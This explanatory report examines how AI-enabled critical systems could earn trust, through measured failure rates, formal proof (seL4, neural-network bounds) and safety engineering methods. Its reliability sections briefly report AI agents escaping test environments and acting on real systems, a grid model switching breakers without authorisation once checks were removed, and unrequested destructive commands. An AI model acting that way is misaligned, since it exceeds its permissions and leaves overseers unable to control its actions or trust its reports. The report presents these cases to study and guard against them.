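# What it would take to trust the AI-enabled networks and devices that society depends on

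## What trust in critical systems means and how much reliability it requires

Power grids, telephone networks, railways, aircraft, cars and medical devices are safety-critical systems, meaning that people can be injured or killed when they fail. Many are also critical infrastructure, the energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance systems whose disruption would seriously harm a society. People expect such systems to fail very rarely, and the best of them do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

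Manufacturers and operators are now building AI into such systems, mostly as learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. One example is a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a camera image. Engineers, regulators and computer scientists have given roughly four answers to the question of what would justify individuals, and society as a whole, in relying completely on the resulting systems. Some would measure how often the system fails. Some would prove mathematically that its critical parts are correct. Others would rely mainly on certification, audit and legal liability. A fourth group would give up complete trust and design the system to survive its own failures. All four groups share a vocabulary and need some idea of how rare a failure has to be.

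### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system without checking it, and a system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. Either can exist without the other. For example, a system's trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Engineers call these components "trusted" because security depends on them, so the term applies even if they have many vulnerabilities.

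Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would disrupt its own service, from not at all to totally. It trusts the other when somebody has judged that level of dependence acceptable. That judgement may be written into a contract, or it may be unthinking, or even unwilling if there is no other supplier. They gauge trust by what the dependent system has done to survive the other's failures. By that test, a hospital with a diesel generator trusts the grid less than a household without one.

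Complete trust, then, can mean relying on a system without personally checking it, when that reliance is justified by evidence about how often the system fails, how bad the failures are, and how it holds up under attack. It cannot mean relying on something that never fails. Avižienis and colleagues state that faults are unavoidable, so no system is ever totally available, reliable, safe or secure. The National Academies committee likewise calls it a misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. An airline passenger who boards without inspecting the engines trusts the aircraft completely in this sense, even though she knows that aircraft sometimes crash.

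Risk combines frequency and severity, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, which is what society accepts in that context. Engineers cannot determine this level from the technology alone. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in war. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery, where the human work that the robot replaces already fails fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

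Reliability calculations based on averages apply less well to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for the rare circumstances to which averages give little weight. Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system resists such attacks.

### Dependability, and how a fault becomes a failure

Dependability is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Avižienis and colleagues offer a second definition that is easier to apply, under which a system is dependable if its service failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. A dependable system can therefore still fail occasionally.

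The term covers five attributes:

- reliability, the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions;
- availability, the share of time for which a service is ready for use;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ease with which people can repair and modify it.

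Security overlaps with these attributes because it includes availability and integrity, but it also adds confidentiality. The attributes can also conflict. A car that stops whenever its sensors disagree may be very safe but rarely available. A telephone network that drops every call after a minute and reconnects immediately has good availability but very poor reliability.

Robustness is the ability to perform acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. Resilience is the ability to limit the effects of a failure or attack, keep essential service going and recover. Every reliability claim holds only for stated operating conditions, meaning the range of users, inputs, environments and connected tools. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability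 in one environment from tests in another.

A fault, such as a mistake in a program, is the cause of an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. An error may lead to a failure, which is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

If a car's neural network was trained on data with almost no overturned lorries, that gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When the car meets a lorry lying across the road, the network may mistake it for an overhead sign, which puts an error in the car's map of its surroundings. Unless a radar reading corrects the map before the car acts on it, the car fails to brake. The failure of a component is a fault in whatever contains it, so the chain then starts again one level up. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later reading overwrites them or a redundant part masks them.

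If every car in a fleet runs the same network, they all share its faults, and one unusual scene can make all of them fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together.

Learned components also make "correct service" harder to define. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. For a component that learns to recognise lorries, nobody has written a specification of what a lorry looks like from every angle. The car industry's standard ISO 21448 covers the resulting hazard, in which a system works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

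### From "Trust in Cyberspace" to trustworthy AI

The National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999) is the best-known statement of the question of whether society's trust in computers is justified. Two US agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Security Agency, had asked for a study of networked computer systems. According to the report's preface, experts had known for some time that such systems were not trustworthy, and most of the technology needed to make them trustworthy was not available, yet the country was coming to depend on them for transport, communication, finance and energy.

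Under the committee's definition, which the archivists' research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, a trustworthy system does what people require of it despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attack, and "it does not do other things". The committee added that assembling trustworthy components is not enough to make a system trustworthy. It presumably aimed the clause about other things at hidden or accidental functions in ordinary software. That requirement is harder for a general-purpose AI model to meet, because the model is designed to be able to do many other things.

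Bill Gates described Trustworthy Computing in a memo to all Microsoft employees on 15 January 2002. The text on Microsoft's site defines it as computing "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony". Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) describes the aim as putting customers' security, and ultimately their trust, at the forefront. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) replied that a company has to earn trust, and that trustworthiness is a harder goal to track than speed or a list of features. The comparison with utilities is open to that objection because it describes how customers feel about electricity, which they hardly think about, and gives no number that anyone could check.

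Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, trace "Trustworthy AI" back to these two documents. They suspect that AI will be the harder case, in part because machine learning can be non-deterministic. Their list of desirable qualities also adds fairness, transparency and accountability to robustness, safety, security and privacy. The additions matter a great deal when a model screens loan applications, but a reliable power supply depends mostly on the older qualities.

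### Three cases

Requirements come in different units, and Littlewood and Strigini match the unit to the job. Three imagined systems show why.

The first is a driverless car at Level 4 of the car industry's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. It drives with no human intervention within a stated domain, such as dry motorways by day. It controls a dangerous process continuously, so the natural measure of its reliability is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

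An AI assistant in the control room of a power grid reads alarms and measurements and advises human operators which lines to switch. Because it acts when asked, the relevant measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand. As the operators stop checking its advice, they trust it more, in the sense that they accept more dependence on it, even if the assistant has not improved. If they let it open and close circuit breakers itself, through the grid's operational technology (the computers and networks that control physical equipment), it becomes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools or devices.

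The last case is a national telephone network in which an AI system chooses routes and reconfigures switches. The loss grows with the length of an outage, so availability is the obvious measure, but it doesn't distinguish a few long outages from many short ones or show how many people each one affects. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini judged rare long outages probably less dangerous than frequent short ones with the same total downtime. A 20-minute outage that affects 10,000 customers amounts to 200,000 lost customer minutes, while a 30-minute outage that affects 1,000 amounts to only 30,000. A bad setting that the AI sends to every switch in the country is a common-cause failure, and it also takes down the emergency number.

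These systems also differ in whether they have a safe state to fall back on when something goes wrong. A car can carry a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the main one and switches to a safe action, such as pulling over, when the main one is about to break a safety limit. A telephone network can't shut down safely, because shutting down cuts off the service people depend on.

### What engineers have actually required

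Littlewood and Strigini collected several reliability requirements that people in the field often quote, and Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, added the one for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. In the table, 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion and 10⁻³ means one in a thousand.

| System | Requirement | What it amounts to | Source |
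|---|---|---|---|
| Civil transport aircraft | Fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, excluding software faults | About a 1 in 10 chance of one such failure among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years | Littlewood and Strigini |
| US air traffic control computer | Unavailability below 10⁻⁷ | About 3 seconds a year | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Safety processor for urban trains | Probability of failure below 10⁻¹² per hour | One failure in about 114 million years | Littlewood and Strigini |
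| Sizewell B reactor protection system | Probability of failure of 10⁻³ per demand | One failure to act in 1,000 calls | Littlewood |
| Systems under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety | Safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1, least critical, to 4, most critical | Traffic lights might need SIL 1, fly-by-wire flight controls SIL 4 | National Academies |

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* classifies systems as ultra-reliable if they have fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, moderately reliable from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, and low in reliability above that. The aircraft and train figures fall in the ultra-reliable range, but the figures are not equally credible.

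The aircraft number has the strongest justification. A thousand aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, will log about 100 million hours in 30 years. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that gives the 1 in 10 chance of a failure shown in the table. Because an aircraft carries many critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement unreasonable. But the original requirement excludes software faults, which people often fail to mention when they quote it. Littlewood and Strigini consider that exclusion indefensible wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

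The railway figure has the weakest support. In 1993 it appeared as a firm requirement, but seven years later Littlewood wrote only that someone had mentioned it for some railway applications. The 3-second limit for air traffic control was relaxed in 1994, when a new contract allowed 5 minutes of complete outage a year, a hundred times as much. Avižienis and colleagues cite this as an example of a fault in the specification, because the original requirement was stricter than anyone could justify and the cost of such excess can make a project fail.

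The reliability figures for Sizewell B's protection system and for an airliner differ by a factor of a million, but they aren't directly comparable because the first counts failures per demand and the second counts failures per hour. Suppose the reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year. A protection system that fails once in a thousand demands would then leave it unprotected about once in a thousand years, or 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a rate that is low mostly because the system is so rarely needed.

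Under IEC 61508, higher safety levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter limits on design and operation. The National Academies committee associates the standard's software part with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The committee also notes that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it.

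### From failures per hour to failures per input

A learned component gives an answer for each input it receives, such as a camera image. To compare it with the table's hourly rates, one has to convert its error rate per input into a rate per hour.

Suppose that each answer is wrong with the same small probability p, and that a single wrong answer brings the system down. The chance of getting through n inputs unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of failure is

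P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for very small p is almost exactly n × p. The permitted error per input is therefore about P divided by n. Butler and Finelli work this out for a flight computer that receives 10 inputs a second on a 10-hour flight. That makes 360,000 inputs. If the chance of failure over the whole flight may not exceed 10⁻⁹, then p may not exceed 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one wrong answer in about 360 trillion. (Whether any feasible test could confirm such a figure is a separate problem, and they thought not.) Their target is 10⁻⁹ per flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The hourly version allows 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input. Either way, the 5 per cent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, is nowhere near.

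The comparison is too strict in one respect, because most of a learned component's wrong answers do not cause a system failure. A car's camera captures the same pedestrian in dozens of successive images, and the next image usually corrects a single misreading. If it took three wrong answers in a row to cause a failure, and if each were independent of the last, the permitted error per input on the 10-hour journey would rise from 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 71,000. This higher limit applies only if the errors are independent, but successive images are nearly identical, and a network that has misread one is quite likely to misread the next.

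The permitted error rate per answer also depends on how often the system has to answer. If the grid assistant gets one question a minute and must meet the same limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, it can be wrong at most 1.67 × 10⁻¹¹ of the time, assuming again that every wrong answer does harm. That is 600 times the error rate permitted for the car, which processes 10 images a second.

For the telephone network, how reliable the AI must be depends on how quickly engineers can reverse its mistakes. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 changes a day, and each bad one takes the network down for 5 minutes. A limit of 5 minutes of downtime a year would then allow one bad change in 365,000. The original air traffic control limit of 3 seconds a year would allow only one in 36.5 million. If engineers could reverse a bad change in 3 seconds, one in 365,000 would meet that limit too.

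## The case for trust based on measured failure rates

All of these conversions start from an error rate that somebody has to measure. Reliability engineers base their case for trust on that measurement. They think a system deserves trust when its makers have defined failure in advance, counted the failures, and divided the count by the system's exposure, which is the amount of use in which it could have failed. Anyone can then compare the resulting rate with a requirement, such as the one failure per thousand demands at Sizewell B.

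Measured rates also show engineers which part to improve. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup fail together. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the backup with probability 10⁻². Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low figure for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the weak point. If the best figure they can justify is 10⁻², and the two failures are independent, the software and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴. This is ten times the probability that C fails, so engineers who worked on C were improving the wrong part.

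### What a reliability claim contains

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this view to AI systems ranging from image classifiers to groups of cooperating agents. They hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a failure definition, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. For example, the claim that a grid assistant is 99 per cent reliable means very little without a description of what it did the other 1 per cent of the time, the network it was used on, and the number of requests it handled.

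The definition of failure has to cover an agent's conduct as well as its answers. For example, an agent that finishes its task by using a password without permission has failed. The operating conditions have to cover expected attacks as well as ordinary use. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system should detect when it has left those conditions and fall back to safe behaviour. The evidence combines tests before release with records from actual use, and it is valid only while the conditions stay materially the same.

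Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that a system gets right, is not such a claim, because it ignores side effects and hides inconsistency. An agent that completes a task on 90 per cent of attempts will succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. Pan and colleagues therefore ask how often all repeated attempts succeed. To estimate risk, they multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. Because most violations by AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, a short record can give a good estimate of how often violations happen but a very poor one of their average severity.

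### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise:

- Technical component failures include wrong predictions, invented facts, and tools or data feeds that stop working.
- In an operating-loop failure, each output may look plausible, but the system picks the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, skips a check or does not stop when it should.
- Agent-conduct failures are actions that nobody authorised, or that breach honesty, privacy, safety or human oversight.
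- Network and governance failures come from the links between agents and from the organisation around them, for example when a crucial fact drops out as one agent summarises its work for the next.

One incident can involve all four kinds of failure. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, some AI agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. As Pan and colleagues interpret it, the agents found a network route out (component), kept going past the boundary (operating loop), acted on systems they had no authority to touch (conduct), and exposed weak oversight of the test (governance). Retraining the model might correct its conduct but would not strengthen the oversight.

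### The methods, and what changes for AI

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers review a design before anything has gone wrong and list how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent or contain the damage. For AI, the list also has to include failures in how the parts work together. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, yet no individual component appears to have failed.

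Accelerated testing saves time on products that last for decades. Engineers run them hot or at high voltage so they fail sooner, then use the results to estimate the failure rate in normal use. Software does not age in this way, but *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests other kinds of stress. Testers can drive a car 200 miles a day instead of 20, show a face-recognition system pairs of identical twins, or test a system in surroundings its training data did not cover.

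An accelerated test can reveal ways a system fails, but it can't supply a failure rate unless the tester knows the acceleration factor, the number that relates failures under stress to failures in normal use. For example, a tester who knows how often a system confuses twins still has to find out how often twins turn up in normal use. Simulator results need a similar correction. In a comparison that Hong and colleagues cite, only 62.5 per cent of the driving tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a track.

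A light bulb fails once, whereas software fails, restarts and fails again. Recurrent-event models describe such a stream of failures with a rate λ that may change over time. If x(u) is the amount of use at time u, then

expected failures between times s and t = ∫ λ(u) x(u) du, taken from s to t

In the standard version, a non-homogeneous Poisson process, the actual number of failures varies around this figure according to a Poisson distribution. The main change for AI is the unit of use. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for a car and calls for an algorithm. If use were measured in calendar time, a car that was never driven would appear perfectly reliable.

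Reliability growth models add the effect of repairs. For ordinary software, they usually assume that each fix removes a fault, so the failure rate falls towards zero as testing continues. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because some errors may be intrinsic to the algorithm. They point to a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that splits the rate in two:

λ(t) = λ₁(t) + λ₂

Repairs reduce λ₁ but not λ₂, so testing cannot bring the failure rate below λ₂. If λ₂ is higher than the job permits, the designers need a different algorithm or a safeguard outside the algorithm. Repairing an AI system may mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions, and retraining can damage abilities the system already had.

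After release, staff continue the work through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS): they log each failure, find its cause, correct it, and compare the failure rate before and after the correction. For an AI agent, the log has to record the software version, the information retrieved, the tools called, the permissions checked, any human intervention, and the exposure.

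### The grid assistant, worked through

The control-room assistant shows how these pieces fit together. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, describe a prototype that runs on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network, meaning a computer model that takes in operational measurements. Its language model only chooses which analysis tools to run and with what settings. Other software does the calculations, and a layer of checks enforces four rules:

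- only approved tools run;
- no request exceeds a limit on steps;
- no action with side effects goes ahead without an operator's approval;
- every number in an answer comes from a calculation.

Breaking any of these rules would count as a failure, as would giving advice that overloads a line or leaving a serious alarm out of a summary. Refusing to advise because the measurements have stopped arriving would not count as a failure.

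The exposure unit depends on the failure. Bad advice should be measured per request, and missed alarms per alarm. Unauthorised switching should be measured per request that required an approval, because the assistant has no chance to open a circuit breaker when it answers questions about yesterday's demand. The operating conditions would include the network, the operators' qualifications, the data feeds and the tools. They would also have to make clear whether storms count, since operators may need advice most in a storm.

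The table applies Pan and colleagues' version of FMEA to the assistant. Two of the table's signals come from other prototypes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) uses voltage violations to rank a language model's proposed switching plans. The agent in *GridMind* (2025) checks that each calculation has converged and that power supplied matches power consumed to within 10⁻⁴ of the system's base unit.

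| Failure mode | Level | Signal to monitor | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that would overload a line or breach voltage limits | Component | Violations when software simulates the plan | Block the plan before the operator sees it |
| Advice based on an old map of the network | Operating loop | Disagreement between the map and live measurements | Refuse to advise until the data agree |
| A failed calculation presented as a result | Operating loop | Convergence and power-balance checks | Return an error message |
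| Switching without approval | Agent conduct | Actions with no matching approval in the log | Single-use approval for one stated action |
| Operators who accept advice without checking it | Network and governance | Share of deliberately planted errors that operators catch | Independent review of high-consequence advice |

In tests of the prototype, Mylonas and colleagues ran their main model 590 times on 118 tasks. It completed 93.7 per cent of the runs and failed about 37 times, or 0.063 times per request. At one request a minute, that would be nearly four failures an hour. But the tasks include twelve families of deliberately hostile inputs, and Ashmore points out that a test yields an operational failure rate only if its inputs occur in the same proportions as in real use. The failure rate in a control room could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark's 0.063.

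All four rules held in every run, and again in 1,416 runs with four different models. Even with no violations in that many runs, the true violation rate could still be about one in 500. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer of checks, the same model went ahead without authorisation in all 45 runs that required approval. The record therefore applies only to the model with the checks in place.

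In service, the log would feed the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Suppose that operators report 30 pieces of bad advice in 100,000 requests, most of them because the assistant lacks data on which lines are out for maintenance. Engineers connect the assistant to the maintenance schedule, and operators report only 10 in the next 100,000 requests. That is good evidence that the repair worked, if the two sets of requests were similar. If the first set came from a stormy winter and the second from a mild spring, the weather might explain the difference.

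### What driverless-car records show

California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report each car's monthly mileage and every disengagement, which is when the car's system or the safety driver decides that the driver should take over. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) includes such records in a public repository. Pan and colleagues used the repository's files on four companies, which contain 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

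They modelled the number of disengagements for each company in each month as a Poisson variable with mean

exp(α + βt) × miles driven

Here t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of its rate per mile. A negative β means the cars are improving. The 95 per cent ranges in the table follow from the standard errors Pan and colleagues report.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles (thousands) | Per thousand miles | Monthly change in rate (95% range) |
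|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate. Zoox had about a quarter as many, but its rate was seven times as high.

Two reasonable analyses of public data from the same period disagree about whether Waymo, the company with the most miles, was improving. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice the mean. When Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to match, Waymo's improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that Waymo's record justifies further monitoring but not a report of progress. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial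 Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, had modelled the period car by car and reported that Waymo's rate fell from near 0.1 per thousand miles to about 0.05. Yili Hong is an author of both papers.

The evidence for Pony AI's steep improvement is also weak. Hong and colleagues note that all its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so its high starting rate is based on a tiny sample. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because the data do not separate busy streets from motorways.

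Disengagements are also only an indirect measure of the failures that passengers care about. The count includes times when a cautious safety driver took over though there was no danger, and it misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

The other two cases that Pan and colleagues report come from controlled tests, so neither supplies a failure rate for a system in service. Zakaria Faddi's group attacked an image classifier with calculated distortions and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Reliability growth models tracked the mistakes better when they included the strength and mix of attacks, which makes this a small accelerated test. Fenglian Pan's group injected errors into a simulated car's object-detection and localisation modules. A model in which an error in one module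 could trigger errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated each module's errors as independent.

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

Public lists of AI incidents cannot substitute for field records because they count failures but not how much the systems were used. If AI agents deleted ten databases in a year, the failure rate would be one in a thousand over ten thousand sessions, but one in a billion over ten billion.

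In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and related systems. They state that none of their counts estimates how common failures are. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved real harm. That share mostly reflects what people choose to publish, and it rises to 40 per cent without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

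The same problem undermines an apparent link between autonomy and harm. Fully autonomous agents caused harm in 54 per cent of their records and simple assistants in 8 per cent. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, compared with 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents. Voluntary aviation safety reports have the same limitation. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns that the reports it collects cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

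Incident lists are still useful for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), because they contain failures that designers might not have imagined. The registry has 92 records of failures that no attacker provoked, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, involve an attacker.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

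A failure count can also understate the risk because the system was lucky. Suppose the grid assistant works from last week's map of the network and recommends opening line 12, which happens to be correct on today's map too. An engineer who counts only wrong answers records a success. On another day, when the correct line differs between the two maps, using the outdated map produces dangerous advice.

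Pan and colleagues propose counting a correct answer reached by luck as a failure. They consider reasoning reliable to the extent that a system repeatedly reaches conclusions by steps that are sound, rest on checked sources, respect the task's constraints, and do not contradict one another from one attempt to the next. They also count it as a success when the system notices a gap in its reasoning and abstains or passes the question to a human.

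This definition is stricter, and it should also produce evidence sooner, because faulty steps that happen to cause no harm are probably more common than accidents. But somebody has to judge the steps, and their mistakes affect the measured failure rate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be made up after it reaches its conclusion, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the steps were sound. For the grid assistant, an engineer can partly avoid this problem by checking which map the logged calculation used rather than relying on the explanation.

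If abstentions count as successes, an assistant that never answered would have a perfect record. Engineers would therefore have to report the share of requests the assistant declined alongside its failure rate, and report that share separately for storms, when data feeds are more likely to drop out.

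## The case for trust based on proof and small trusted components

A failure rate describes the whole grid assistant, including its language model. Researchers in formal methods, who use mathematical proof to check software, and in high-assurance security would rather not have to trust the whole system. They want to design it so that most of it has no power to cause harm, then prove that the small remainder is correct. Operators could then rely on the circuit breakers staying closed without knowing how often the language model is wrong, because the model would have no way to open them.

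### Keeping the trusted part small

That remainder is the trusted computing base. On most computers it is very large, because it includes the whole kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware. If one serious fault survived in every 10,000 lines of code, a kernel of 20 million lines would contain 2,000 of them, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would contain one.

The US Department of Defense built its 1985 computer security standard, known as the Orange Book, around this idea. The standard describes a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse in full. The standard grades systems from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At the C levels, the owner of a file decides who may read it. At the B levels, the system also enforces labels such as "secret"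 that the owner cannot override. A1 has the same protections as B3 but also requires a formal proof that the design obeys the security policy.

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, separate what a product does from how thoroughly evaluators have examined it. The vendor states what the product protects against and which parts the examination covers. Evaluators assign an assurance level from EAL1, for functional testing, to EAL7, for a formally verified design. A product can earn a high level even if its vendor claims very little, so a buyer has to read the claims as well as the level.

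Neither A1 nor EAL7 requires a mathematical proof about the code itself. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2023) distinguishes assurance (systematic evaluation and testing) from formal verification (mathematical proof) and certification (an independent examiner's confirmation that either was done right). Under these definitions, for most of these levels, a certificate means that an examiner has confirmed careful testing and review.

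### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that handles only memory, scheduling and communication between programs, and leaves nearly everything else to ordinary programs running on top of it. In 2009 its developers completed a proof, which a computer checked, that the kernel's C code does what its specification says.

The developers worked with three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a more detailed version, and the C code. The abstract specification defines what each operation may do, for example that the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The detailed version defines how, with queues and priorities. The developers proved that every step the C code can take has a matching step in the detailed version, and that every step in the detailed version has a match in the abstract specification. Matching steps always end in matching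 states, so the proof covers any number of steps, and the C code can never do anything that the abstract specification forbids. This rules out whole classes of common faults, such as buffer overflows.

The seL4 project later also proved, for some processors, that the machine code matches the C code and that the kernel stops one program from altering another's data, using up its resources or reading its secrets without authorisation.

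The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of tests and use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference, because the same developers wrote both kinds of code and ran hundreds of tests on every change. However, the project made the count itself, and it defines a defect as a departure from the specification, so the kernel would reproduce any mistake in the specification without it counting as a defect.

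Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The group verified 7,500 of the original kernel's 8,700 lines of C with a 200,000-line proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line verified. It later estimated that verified critical software costs $200 to $400 per line. At that price, a 10,000-line component would cost $2 million to $4 million, which is affordable for a power grid, while a 20-million-line operating system would cost at least $4 billion.

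Changes to the kernel also take a lot of work to verify. Adding one feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because the change invalidated facts that other parts of the proof relied on. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a proof that depended on the details of one model would rarely be up to date.

The proof also rests on assumptions and leaves gaps, and an attacker would naturally start there. The seL4 project lists assumptions about assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware, and direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

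With such a kernel, engineers can run the grid assistant's language model in one compartment and give access to the circuit breakers only to a small gate program in another. Whatever the model outputs, it can reach a breaker only by sending the gate a request. The kernel can't determine whether the gate should grant that request, and in a car the equivalent decision depends on how a neural network interprets a camera image.

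### Proving a property of a neural network

Even without a full specification of such a network, it is possible to prove single properties of it. Take a toy network that decides whether a car should brake. Its two inputs, a and b, are the camera's and the radar's estimates of how near an obstacle is, with larger numbers for nearer obstacles. It has two internal neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

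h₂ = max(0, a − b)

y = h₁ − 2.4 h₂

The car brakes if y is above zero. The neuron h₂ makes the network discount an obstacle when the camera places it nearer than the radar does. The property to prove is that the car brakes whenever both readings are between 1 and 2.

Interval bounds cover all of the infinitely many pairs of readings, where testing could cover only some, by passing whole ranges through the network. If a and b both lie between 1 and 2, then a + b lies between 2 and 4, and so does h₁. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y that these ranges allow is 2 − 2.4 × 1 = −0.4, which is below zero, so the attempt at a proof fails.

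It fails even though the property is true. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which needs a to be 1, with the highest h₂, which needs a to be 2, and a can't be both. Splitting the range of a in half reduces the error:

| Range of a (b from 1 to 2) | h₁ | h₂ | Lowest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1 | −0.4 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 2 to 3.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.5 to 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |

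In both halves y stays above zero, so the car always brakes and the proof is complete. (The true minimum is 0.6, when a is 2 and b is 1.)

The best verifiers work in much the same way, but they track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds and requires fewer splits. For an image classifier, they usually prove local robustness, meaning that the classifier's answer cannot change when every pixel of one image varies by a small amount. The number of pieces can double with each split, and the National Academies committee gives this exponential growth as one reason precise methods struggle even with medium-sized networks.

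### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the splitting by giving up certainty. The user adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and a slight shift cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer's true share of the copies is at least p, the answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

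R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, each of which ranges from 0 to 1.

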